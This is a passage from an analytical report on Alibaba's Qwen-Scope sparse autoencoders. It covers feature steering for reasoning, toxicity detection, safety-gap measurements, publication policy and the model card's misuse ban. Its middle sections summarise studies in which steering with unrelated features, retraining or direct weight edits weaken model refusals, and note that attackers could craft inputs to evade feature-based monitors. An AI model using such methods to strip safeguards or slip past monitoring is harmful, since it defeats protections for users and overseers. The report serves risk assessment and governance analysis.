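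Two of the 8B model's scores fell by more than two points after SASFT, so *Qwen-Scope* is too generous in describing the method as maintaining or marginally improving performance. But the losses don't follow a pattern, since the smaller model did worse in maths and better on MMLU. The table gives no margins of error, so many of the smaller changes may be noise. The alternative remedy, which made unwanted words less probable, lowered the 8B model's HellaSwag score by 7.97 points, so SASFT, which works through features, did less harm there.

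The RL results are more consistent. In all three models, maths scores rose by more than they did with ordinary RL, and instruction-following fell. The team does not explain the gain in maths. Preventing loops may have let the models finish calculations they could already do, since a reply stuck in a loop never reaches an answer.

In the team's safety training experiment, targeted examples gave the model a higher accuracy score than untargeted ones. That score combines two kinds of error. The share of harmless prompts that the model refused fell from 36% to 20.5%, but the share of harmful prompts it failed to refuse rose from 20% to 24%. Its GSM8K score was 77.03%, higher than the 74.45% from untargeted examples but lower than the 79% without safety training.

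None of these experiments steered a model towards correct answers. The Qwen team had abandoned that idea early on, and it is unclear whether better features would have made it work.

### Can features improve reasoning?

Two of the contributors to *Qwen-Scope* had already worked on a narrower and more successful study, *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried to change how a model approaches a problem without giving it the solution. They chose five strategies: restating the problem, planning, backtracking, checking an answer by another method, and exploring a hypothesis.

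The researchers trained SAEs with 65,536 features each on the last layer of Qwen3-8B and of a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. They kept only features that made words typical of a strategy more likely, which left 143 candidates in the Llama model and 357 in Qwen3-8B. They then steered with each candidate on a small set of competition maths problems and picked the best feature for each strategy.

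Three language models judged whether the steered text showed the intended strategy more clearly than the unsteered text. On AIME, a maths competition, steering with the features achieved this in 76% of cases on average, compared with 43% for inserting a written instruction into the model's reasoning and 41% for making words typical of the strategy, such as "alternatively", more likely. The features therefore did more than make the model use those words more often. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the features worked in 87% of cases.

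Getting the model to change its approach is easier than getting it to reach the right answer. Fang and colleagues collected wrong answers, added the word "wait" so that the model would keep reasoning, and steered the reasoning that followed. A separately trained program chose the strategy for each problem.

| Share of wrong answers corrected | Llama, "wait" only | Llama, with steering | Qwen3-8B, "wait" only | Qwen3-8B, with steering |
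|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 21% | 33% | 18% | 24% |
| AIME 2025 | 1% | 6% | 7% | 14% |
| GPQA | 6% | 12% | 5% | 12% |

The average gain of 7 percentage points, which the paper's abstract calls an improvement in accuracy, applies only to questions the model had already got wrong. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, correcting an extra 7% of the other 20 adds one or two right answers. In practice, nobody would know in advance which 20 to steer, and the error-correction test doesn't show how many correct answers the same steering would turn wrong.

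In a preliminary test, subtracting the features instead made the strategies 30% less frequent and the reasoning 14% shorter. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports that steering could similarly increase or decrease backtracking and expressions of uncertainty, again in models that had already learned to reason.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that "reasoning features" represent reasoning at all. Researchers often find these features by comparing worked solutions with ordinary text, but the two also differ in vocabulary. A feature that responds to "wait" or "let's break this down" would pass this test even if it had nothing to do with reasoning.

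Ma and colleagues argue that SAEs are especially prone to this confusion. In their simplified model, a reasoning activation has a constant part, such as the cue "wait", and a part that varies from text to text and is spread thinly over many directions. An SAE penalized for every feature it uses will keep the cue and drop most of the rest. Suppose the cue has strength 1, the variation is spread over 100 directions with a typical strength of 0.1 each, and the penalty lowers every strength by 0.2, removing anything weaker than that. The cue survives at a strength of 0.8, while about 95% of the other directions disappear, even though all 100 together had as much energy as the cue. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK SAEs, the type that Qwen uses.

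They tested the idea in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. For each feature, they then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated it into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features became noticeably more active.

For the features that passed, Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched for counterexamples, either non-reasoning text that activated the feature or reworded reasoning that didn't. It examined 248 features and classified none of them as genuine reasoning features.

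The team also steered Gemma 3 12B with three of the top features. One left the AIME score at 26.7%, while the others reduced it to 20% and 10%. On GPQA, the score fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. The last two scores are below what guessing would give on a four-option test, though the abstract calls the changes minimal. The experiment was small and used only one steering strength, so it doesn't rule out that weaker steering would help.

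The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Ma and colleagues set a strict standard, that a feature must respond to reasoning regardless of wording, and applied it to single features chosen by when they are active. Fang and colleagues chose features by their effect on the output. A feature that fails the first test can still be useful for steering the model, because a model that has learned to reason may change course after writing "wait" or "alternatively". In that case, steering triggers a habit the model learned in training. Neither study provides evidence that editing a feature can enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

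### Is steering better than asking?

Even when steering draws out an ability, the tool adds little if a user could get the same result by typing a request. Wu and colleagues tested this with 500 concepts. They had two Gemma 2 models respond to ordinary instructions while including a given concept. A language model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was a kind of average that drops to zero if any of the three is zero.

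Prompting scored 0.894 on average, compared with 0.165 for SAE steering. Prompting's score rose from about 0.71 in the 2-billion-parameter model to 1.07 in the 9-billion-parameter one, while SAE steering stayed at about 0.17. Better feature selection has since narrowed the gap but not closed it.

The poor result was surprising because the best-known demonstration of steering had looked effective. For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic offered the public a version of Claude with a strengthened feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model brought up the bridge constantly and sometimes answered as if it were the bridge.

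Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, tried to reproduce this with an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a feature for the Eiffel Tower. The useful range of strengths was narrow. Below 5, the model behaved almost normally. Well above 10, it produced gibberish such as "E E E E E". The right strength also depended on the question. At 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, but a request for business ideas showed no obvious effect. At 11, the business ideas included the Eiffel Tower, but the answer to "Who are you?" became incoherent.

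Louapre settled on 8.5 and tested it on 400 instructions, using the same kind of scoring as AxBench. The steered model scored 0.44, while the unsteered model scored 1.67 when a prompt told it to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response. Setting the feature to a fixed strength instead of adding to it helped, as did penalizing repeated words, but steering eight features at once was only slightly better than steering one. Louapre concluded that prompting was still the better method.

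Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the comparison can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow prompts. That is a reasonable objection to using the comparison as a test of SAEs, but it matters less for judging what a release makes possible, since anyone who can steer an open-weight model can also prompt it.

Steering features sometimes works better than prompting. Written instructions were much worse than features at changing a model's strategy partway through a long solution. With Phi-3 Mini, an instruction to consider safety was better than steering at stopping jailbreaks spread over several turns, and it barely lowered benchmark scores, but it was much worse than steering at stopping single harmful prompts.

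### Which edits interfere with a capability?

Qwen's prohibition covers using interpretability tools to "interfere with model capabilities" for purposes other than scientific research. Nearly every edit does that to some extent, as measured by benchmark scores. A company that used SASFT to keep its customer-service chatbot from drifting into Chinese might lower the model's MMLU score by two points without noticing. Strengthening refusals to protect users might lower scores far more, as it did when O'Brien and colleagues tried it on Phi-3 Mini.

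The size of the change doesn't show whether Alibaba would want to prevent an edit. The Phi-3 Mini edit was meant to make the model safer but ruined its maths, while someone with bad intentions would want to leave the model's other abilities intact. Under the prohibition's wording, whether a change to a capability is forbidden depends on the user's purpose, which a benchmark can't measure.

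## Can editing features lead to harmful output, and how much risk does that add?

A language model has to represent insults to understand them, so an SAE's dictionary contains features for unpleasant text. A company can use such a feature to find and remove insults, but someone could also try strengthening it to make the model's replies more insulting. O'Brien and colleagues strengthened a feature to make Phi-3 Mini refuse more often, and weakening that feature could perhaps make the model refuse less often.

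*Qwen-Scope* cites research suggesting that a model's refusals are partly separate from its knowledge. On this account, a model learns what harmful content is during its initial general training, and safety training only links that concept to a way of responding. If someone weakens the link, the model still has the knowledge.

How much risk feature editing adds depends on the kind of harm. A clumsy insult can still hurt, but dangerous instructions have to be correct to work, so the concern about instructions applies mainly to models that already contain the necessary information.

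### Features that detect toxic text

The Qwen team tested whether features could detect toxic text without a separately trained classifier. They used Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B and a public collection of toxic and clean texts in 13 languages, including English, Chinese, Amharic and Tatar. Each language had about 5,000 examples, half of them toxic. The team used 4,000 to choose features and kept 1,000 for testing.

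They scored each feature by taking the percentage of toxic examples that activated it at least once and subtracting the percentage of clean examples that did. For instance, a feature that was active in 80% of toxic texts and 5% of clean ones would score 75 points. They kept up to ten of the highest-scoring features in a layer and flagged any new text that activated at least one.

In English, classifiers using features from each model's best layer had F1 scores above 0.90. F1 combines the share of toxic texts that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. For example, a classifier that caught 450 of the 500 toxic test texts and wrongly flagged 50 of the 500 clean ones would score 0.90. Using more than a few features improved the scores only slightly.

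Toxic text is usually much rarer than that. If only 100 of 10,000 messages were toxic, the same classifier would catch 90 of them but also flag 990 harmless messages. It would therefore be better for choosing which messages to review than for deleting them automatically.

With a tenth of the labelled examples, the method kept about 99% of its performance, averaged over the 13 languages. Features chosen in English also worked well on Russian and French, less well on Arabic and Chinese, and especially poorly on Amharic. They transferred better and more consistently in the larger model. A company could therefore start with English examples, but would probably have to collect some in languages very different from English.

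A moderator can also trace each flag to a particular feature, layer and word, which is harder with an ordinary trained classifier. This helps defenders, but only if they have the SAE.

It is less clear how much the same features would help someone produce toxic text. *Qwen-Scope* reports no steering experiments with them, and Arad and colleagues found that features that detect something well are often bad at influencing the output. A high detection score is therefore weak evidence that steering with a feature would help produce toxic text.

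Evasion is a more direct risk. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, points out that if a monitoring system relies on publicly known features, attackers may write inputs that avoid activating them. A company that builds its filter from a public SAE lets attackers study part of the filter in advance.

### Harmless edits that weaken refusals

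People can also weaken a safeguard by accident. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered models in directions unrelated to refusing and checked whether the models still refused. They tested Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Falcon models with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters.

They used a public set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories. Another language model labeled each reply safe or unsafe, and the compliance rate is the share labeled unsafe. The model labeled incoherent replies safe so that they could not inflate the rate.

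Random directions raised the compliance rate from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and the request. Across all 100 requests, the average was 17% for Llama 3 8B and 10% for Qwen2.5 7B. The team then tested 1,000 features from Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and found an average of 11%.

Of the 1,000 features, 668 led the model to comply with at least five of the requests it would otherwise have refused. The most effective feature, labeled "brand identity", led it to comply with 49. In some replies, the model gave the harmful content after a disclaimer or presented it as fiction.

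Korznikov and colleagues found it hard to predict which feature would weaken which refusal. A feature that weakened the refusal of one request often failed on others, even in the same category. A developer therefore can't just block a short list of dangerous features, and the researchers conclude that screening all features against all possible harmful requests would be infeasible in practice. They do not establish why the effect occurs, though overlap between features is one possible explanation.

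Unnoticed side effects are a serious problem for anyone who uses steering to control a product. A company might strengthen a brand identity feature to give its chatbot a consistent style, check that the style is right, and never notice that the chatbot had become less likely to refuse harmful requests.

The study is weaker evidence that publishing an SAE helps attackers. Korznikov and colleagues report that SAE features raised compliance by 2 to 4 percentage points more than random directions did, but they tested this on a single request. In the tests with all 100 requests, features averaged lower compliance than random directions in Llama 3 8B, although the two tests used different versions of the model and different settings. In both tests, most of the effect was available without an SAE. The team also built directions without an SAE that were meant to work across many requests. These raised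 compliance about fourfold on average but did worse in one of the Qwen2.5 models.

A compliance rate also doesn't measure whether a reply would help anyone. The judge assessed whether replies were harmful, not whether their instructions worked. Strong steering can make a reply wrong but still fluent, as in Goodfire's experiment with pirate speech, and it could do the same to harmful instructions.

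The results also vary a lot between models. *Breaking Bad*, a 2025 safety audit of eight open models, found that interpretability-based steering produced harmful replies up to 91% of the time in a Llama 3.3 model, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b remained robust. *White box attacks on the best open weight model*, a 2026 forum post about Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, reports that steering was extremely effective at removing political bias but much less effective against refusals.

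Other kinds of editing carry a different risk. Barez and colleagues note that knowledge editing can insert misinformation into a model as readily as it can correct errors.

### What people can already do by retraining

Whether these findings are a reason to worry about Qwen-Scope depends on how much risk it adds. Anyone who can steer an open-weight model can also retrain it, and retraining is already an effective way to weaken refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with less than $200 of computing. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that people can remove such safeguards in minutes with a few dozen training examples.

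Retraining can also weaken a safeguard by accident. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that even common, harmless datasets can do this, so a model may lose its original safeguards when a company adapts it for its own purposes.

Some people don't need to retrain a model, because others have shared modified ones. In CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test*, Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism reports an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on such models. Moreover, most of Qwen-Scope's SAEs were trained on base models, which presumably have little refusal training to weaken.

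A published SAE could still add to the risk in three ways: by making misuse cheaper, by making it easier for people with little skill, or by leaving the altered model more capable than retraining would.

The argument that editing tools add risk by lowering costs is weak. If weakening a large model's safeguards already costs less than $200, a free tool would save an attacker very little money. The attacker would also have to spend time finding a suitable feature and steering strength, and keep steering the model for as long as it was in use.

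The argument about skill is more plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from open-weight models, although highly motivated attackers remain a concern. A web page with labelled features and a slider is easier to use than a training program. But none of the steering studies described here compared what unskilled people could do with and without a published SAE, so it is unknown how much one would help them.

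Researchers have measured part of the argument about capability, in a study that set out to answer a broader question.

### How much safeguards hold back

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, studied how much dangerous capability a model's safeguards conceal. They compared Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with their safeguards intact to versions whose safeguards they had removed. They call the difference in dangerous capability the safety gap.

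They measured dangerous capability in two parts. To test knowledge, they used nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless, but people who can answer them are likely to know related dangerous things. To test whether a model would comply with harmful requests, they wrote 283 open-ended requests about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks. A language model judged whether each reply complied.

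The score is the two results multiplied together, so a model that answers 80% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with half of the harmful requests scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The table below shows scores for biology, calculated from the published results. The retrained models were trained on examples of harmful requests and compliant answers.

| Model | Safeguards intact | After retraining | Safety gap |
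|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

In the Llama family, the gap roughly doubled between the smallest and largest models. It also grew from about 0.21 to 0.59 in chemistry and from 0.20 to 0.51 in cybersecurity. The 70B model is the exception in the table. It complied with 18% of the biology requests even with its safeguards intact, which left less room for a gap.

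The Qwen2.5 family shows a second reason for the gap to grow. The two smallest models already complied with about three-quarters of the biology requests, so they had hardly any safeguards to remove, and retraining the smallest one even lowered its score. The larger models had more knowledge but also refused more requests. Testing only the released versions would have made the 72B model look safer than the 1.5B model, although the 72B model was considerably more capable once its safeguards were gone.

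Removing the safeguards hardly changed the scores on the knowledge questions. This supports the idea that safety training changes how a model responds and leaves its knowledge in place.

Harmless retraining also had a large effect. After training on 1,000 harmless exchanges, including some refusals, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 86% of the biology requests, up from almost none. When Korznikov and colleagues steered the same model with harmless features, it complied with 11% of their requests on average. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that steering is not unusually dangerous compared with what companies already do to open models.

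Dombrowski and colleagues note that they studied only two families of models, neither of which had safeguards designed to survive retraining. They also note that a model may be worse at real dangerous tasks than at multiple-choice questions, in which case the scores are too high.

### Does editing preserve more of the model's ability?

Besides retraining, the FAR.AI team suppressed refusals by editing the weights directly, which requires no training. The technique came from interpretability research, and it is the best available test of whether understanding a model's internals helps someone remove its safeguards without damaging the model.

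To check for damage, the team asked each model 100 harmless trivia questions and had Claude 3.5 Haiku rate the quality of the answers.

| Model | Original | Retrained on harmful examples | Directly edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Retraining made the answers noticeably worse, especially in small models, while the direct edit barely affected them. With only 100 questions, differences of one or two points mean little, but the losses from retraining are too large and consistent to be chance. These losses had not shown up in the multiple-choice tests.

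So knowledge of a model's internals can help someone remove its safeguards while preserving more of its ability. This is the strongest measured evidence against the claim that interpretability adds nothing to the risk of open weights. But the direct edit does not use an SAE, so people can already do it without Qwen-Scope. To show that a published SAE adds risk, researchers would have to demonstrate that it works better than the direct edit or works where the direct edit fails.

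The FAR.AI study did not test activation steering. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), Dombrowski and colleagues' summary of the work, lists it among the techniques that their toolkit does not yet include. The limited evidence on SAE steering suggests that it can reduce a model's capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues found that strengthening a refusal feature sharply lowered Phi-3 Mini's test scores. Weakening a feature might do less damage, but their experiment does not show this.

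### Measurements on newer models

Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 are old models by now, and more recent tests give a mixed picture of what safeguards hold back.

OpenAI made the most direct attempt to measure marginal risk before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models. The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. It may have been slightly better at biology than existing open models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored about as well. These results contributed to OpenAI's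 decision to release the models.

A developer could test an interpretability tool in the same way, by giving two teams the same model and harmful goal but only one team the tool. The difference between their results would be the tool's marginal risk. *Qwen-Scope* reports no such test.

For some newer models, an editing tool adds little to the risk of misuse by unskilled people, because they can already get past the safeguards almost every time. In *Security Stress Test* (May 2026), FAR.AI reported that low-skilled attackers got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts in every area it tested.

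Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, from July 2026, raises a similar point about cyberattacks. The British and American government institutes that test AI models evaluated it jointly in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to Forkast, a news site, they found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Steering can't add risk by weakening refusals in cases where the model already doesn't refuse.

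The evaluation also shows how quickly the models themselves are improving. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. GLM-5.2, which the institutes considered the most capable open-weight model for such work in June, reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5.

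This progress complicates the marginal-risk argument. If each release only has to add little risk beyond what is already available, a long series of releases can all pass that test and still add up to a large increase in risk. The comparison also goes out of date. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open models only several months behind the best closed ones, so a tool published for today's models may soon have successors that work on much more capable models.

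### Should researchers publish such tools?

Barez and colleagues consider interpretability techniques inherently dual-use, but they don't think this justifies restricting the research. They argue that a better understanding of complex systems has often helped both attackers and defenders, and that openness lets outsiders check results and find failures that might otherwise stay hidden. In their view, the problem is how to use and evaluate the techniques responsibly.

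They still advise researchers to weigh the possible harm before publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, and to hold back when the risk warrants it. They also say that researchers who find a weakness in a model people are using should work with its developer to fix it before publishing. That advice is harder to follow with an open-weight model, since a fix won't reach copies already downloaded.

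One reason for more caution is that a release is permanent. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), an AI developer's account of its own policy, recommends choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" and releasing models in stages. For an interpretability tool, this might mean giving it to a limited group of researchers first. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concedes that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warns against treating this as evidence of safety, because waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

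Those two works are about models, and the argument is weaker for tools. An SAE gives people another way to control a model they already have, whereas an open-weight model gives them abilities they may not otherwise have. *The Open-Weight Paradox* makes a related objection even to restrictions on models, arguing that the most dangerous modifications need so little computing power that limiting distribution leaves the underlying weakness in place.

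Some researchers already publish methods for studying harmful material while withholding the most directly harmful material itself. FAR.AI released a toolkit that removes safeguards, so that developers could measure the consequences, but it left out the answers to its questions about weapons. OpenAI described its retrained versions of gpt-oss but kept the models private.

Present evidence favors publishing SAEs over withholding them. The Qwen team's toxicity detector and targeted safety training require an SAE, while attackers have cheaper and better-tested alternatives. But this conclusion depends partly on current safeguards being weak. If developers built safeguards that survived retraining, those alternatives would stop working, and an SAE that still offered a way around the safeguards would add far more risk than it does now.

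## What does a prohibition in a model card say and do?

Alibaba's model cards for Qwen-Scope include its ban on misuse, which is an unusual place to put one. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish three layers of control over an open-weight model. The model card describes the model, the acceptable use policy sets norms for using it, and the licence covers legal permission.

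The card for a hypothetical translation model might warn that it makes mistakes with medical terms and gets one dose in fifty wrong. The model's AUP might forbid using it to translate prescriptions, and its licence might grant the right to use the model only to people who follow the AUP. Ignoring the warning is merely careless, but someone who breaks the licence condition may lose the right to use the model.

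Klyman (2024) notes in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that model cards are not enforceable contracts, and that licences and terms of service generally don't refer to them. Listing a use as "out of scope" in a model card is therefore a less serious restriction than prohibiting it in an acceptable use policy (AUP). Developers try to make an AUP binding by including it in a licence or terms of service.

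Klyman also separates rules for users from rules for the model itself. A developer can build its AUP into a model through refusal training. If someone edits the refusal behavior out of an open-weight model, only the written rule is left.

In the three-sentence "Caution" section of the *Qwen-Scope* card, Alibaba informs readers of consequences, marks conduct as unacceptable and purports to withdraw legal permission. The clearest example is the statement that violators "will have their authorization automatically terminated", which does all three. A card can do the first two by itself, but it can withdraw permission only if that permission depends on the card, and Alibaba grants permission in a separate licence.

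Deng and colleagues make a milder request in the technical report, *Qwen-Scope*, that the cards leave out. They "strongly urge" people not to use the tool or the Qwen language models in any way that "violates human ethical values", but they attach no penalty to this request.

### The ban, clause by clause

The first half of the ban applies to people who use interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes". This almost certainly means any purpose other than scientific research, though it could mean research that is unscientific. Alibaba doesn't define scientific research. A university laboratory clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a company's research department or a hobbyist repeating a steering experiment for a blog does. Alibaba's own work on stray Chinese would be hard to classify, because it produced both a conference paper and a way to fix a fault in a product.

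The scope of the research exception is also unclear. The ban covers interfering with capabilities and generating harmful content, and the phrase about research comes before both, so it could apply to both or only to the first. Researchers may generate harmful content in order to study it only if the exception applies to both. Korznikov and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 models and counted the harmful replies. Under the narrower reading, the ban would forbid anyone from repeating that experiment with Qwen-Scope, although Alibaba needs such tests to find out how well its safeguards work.

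The first half forbids interfering with "model capabilities". Alibaba doesn't specify which capabilities, or whose models. Nearly every edit changes some benchmark score, so the scope of the clause depends heavily on what "interfere" means. In ordinary English, to interfere with something is to hinder it, and on that narrow reading the clause covers sabotage, such as making a competitor's chatbot repeat itself endlessly. It could also be read more broadly to cover any deliberate change.

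The narrow reading may not cover weakening refusals, the main safety worry about feature editing. Refusing is a trained behavior, and the FAR.AI team found that removing it hardly changed a model's score on knowledge questions. Someone who used Qwen-Scope to weaken refusals could therefore argue that every capability was still intact. Deng and colleagues admit that safeguards against misuse are insufficient, but they don't mention tampering with safeguards in their ban. Meta's current policy for Llama and Google's for Gemma address the problem more directly, with clauses on circumventing safeguards.

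The clause also refers to "interpretability tools" in general, not only to Qwen-Scope. Taken literally, it would apply to someone using Kroonen AI's independent SAE for a Qwen model, but Alibaba can't terminate a permission that someone else gave.

The second half forbids people to "fabricate, generate, and disseminate" harmful information. The "and" could mean that the ban applies only to someone who does all three, which would exempt a person who generates such information but keeps it private. Alibaba probably meant to forbid each of the three.

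For the prohibition to apply, the information must also violate "public order, good morals, and socialist core values". The card gives pornographic, violent, discriminatory and incendiary content as examples. These categories are broad. War novels and much historical writing are violent, for instance, and the card has no exception for fiction, news or education.

Detecting such content is probably allowed. Klyman notes that AUPs generally restrict requests to generate forbidden content, and that models will still classify how toxic a text is when asked. On that reading, a company could use the Qwen team's toxicity detector without breaking the rule. Writing new safety training data is less clearly allowed, because the examples normally include harmful requests for the model to refuse, and a person or a model has to write those requests.

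Automatic termination is stricter than Alibaba's usual practice, judging by the licence that Alibaba Cloud attached to Qwen2.5-72B in 2024. Under that agreement, the company "may terminate" a user's rights after a breach, but termination is automatic only if the user sues over intellectual property. In either case, the user must then delete the material and stop using it. Qwen-Scope has its own licence file, so the 2024 agreement is only a guide to how Alibaba has written such terms.

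A warning in a model card can get lost when the model is redistributed. The 2024 agreement requires anyone who redistributes the material to include a copy of the agreement and a short attribution notice, but not the model card. Copies of the Qwen-Scope cards on the Chinese code-sharing site GitCode reproduce the ban word for word, but under terms like those of 2024, someone could leave it out by passing on only the weights and the licence.

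Alibaba adds that violators "shall bear all legal liabilities arising therefrom", but a victim who sued Alibaba would not have agreed to that term. The 2024 agreement is more specific about users' liability. They must defend Alibaba Cloud against third-party claims arising from their use of the material and pay any resulting losses, even if they did nothing wrong.

Finally, the project owner, presumably Alibaba, reserves the "right of final interpretation", which is the right to decide what its own rule means. Under the 2024 agreement, disputes go to the people's courts in Hangzhou, where a judge could disagree with Alibaba's reading. The right to interpret the rule matters a lot because the rule is so vague that a user can study it carefully and still not know whether Alibaba would object to a project.

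### Where the list of forbidden content comes from

Much of the card's vocabulary comes from Chinese regulation. Article 4 of China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (July 2023) requires services to uphold core socialist values and forbids violent and obscene content and the promotion of ethnic hatred and discrimination, among other things. The card refers to the same values and lists three of the same kinds of content. Its phrase "public order and good morals" is older and comes from Chinese civil law.

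As Klyman explains, the 2023 measures also require providers to act against people who use their services for illegal activities, for instance by warning them, limiting functions or ending the service. Official guidance from February 2024 lists 31 risks that developers must prohibit, including subverting state power and endangering national security. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose any AUP that applies, but doesn't require them to forbid any particular use.

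So Alibaba has reasons to publish this kind of language regardless of what a particular tool can do. The list of prohibited content would also suit a chatbot or a video site, and it doesn't reflect anything the Qwen team learned about editing features. Only the part about interfering with capabilities was written for an interpretability tool.

The list is also short compared with other developers' rules. Klyman collected the AUPs of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024, 19 of them in the United States and 12 with openly available weights for their main models. Klyman found 127 distinct kinds of use that at least one policy explicitly prohibited.

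| Prohibited use | Policies that name it, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Misinformation or disinformation | 26 |
| Harassment or abuse | 26 |
| Violating privacy | 21 |
| Discrimination | 21 |
| Harming children, including sexual abuse material | 21 |
| Political content | 9 |
| Medical advice | 8 |
| Weapons | 7 |
| Surveillance | 7 |
| Plagiarism | 4 |

The total of 127 partly reflects differences in wording, because Klyman put two clauses in the same category only if their language was nearly identical. A policy that doesn't name weapons may still forbid illegal or dangerous activity in general.

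The Qwen-Scope card lists only one of the five most common prohibitions, discrimination. It covers misinformation at most indirectly, through the word "fabricate", and has nothing specific on harassment, privacy or children. Anthropic's policy listed 69 prohibited uses, OpenAI's and Cohere's listed 46 each, and that of Writer, a smaller company, listed 14. A long list gives users more warning of what a developer objects to, although Klyman found that developers rarely explain how they enforce their prohibitions.

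Some developers write restrictions into their acceptable use policies for reasons other than safety, such as to stop competitors or whole industries from using their models.

### Can a company use Qwen-Scope to improve a product?

Most businesses that download Qwen-Scope will want to know whether they can use it to fix their own chatbots. Alibaba's promotional language suggests that they can. The technical report is subtitled "Turning Sparse Features into Development Tools for Large Language Models", and Deng and colleagues describe features as "control knobs" that developers can use during training. Alibaba advertises "immense potential for model optimization" in the opening paragraph of each card, well before the ban. Alibaba Cloud (2026) says interpretability could drive "model evolution" and asks the public for "innovative and interesting use cases".

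But a company that edits a model to sell a better product isn't obviously doing scientific research. Whether it breaks the rule depends on which meaning of "interfere" Alibaba intended. The table shows how both meanings apply to examples, most of them based on experiments described earlier.

| Use of the tool | If "interfere" means damage | If "interfere" means any deliberate change |
|---|---|---|
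| A university makes a model repeat itself to study why that happens | Allowed as research | Allowed as research |
| A company checks whether its tests overlap | Allowed | Allowed |
| A company trains its chatbot to stop lapsing into Chinese | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A hobbyist gives a model a classical Chinese style | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A company makes a model repeat itself to create bad examples for training | Unclear | Forbidden |
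| Someone weakens a model's refusals for private use | Unclear | Forbidden |

The broad reading would forbid much of what Alibaba advertises, so the company more likely meant the narrow one. But even the narrow reading doesn't fit perfectly, because the Qwen team steered a model into repeating itself during reinforcement learning. That was interference in the strictest sense, though it was meant to improve the model. To allow it, Alibaba would have to judge an edit by its overall aim and ignore the individual step.

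Alibaba could also treat all model development as scientific research. This would remove the conflict, but the first half of the ban would then forbid little, since almost anyone who edits a model could claim to be developing it. Or the company may have added standard legal language without comparing it to the rest of the release.

The uncertainty mainly affects careful users. A bank's lawyers might insist on written permission from Alibaba before letting its engineers use the tool, and a small company might avoid the trouble by choosing another tool. An unclear definition of research is unlikely to deter someone who wants to produce abusive material. Alibaba could remove most of the problem by adding a sentence that says developers may use Qwen-Scope to improve their own lawful products.

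### How other developers release similar tools

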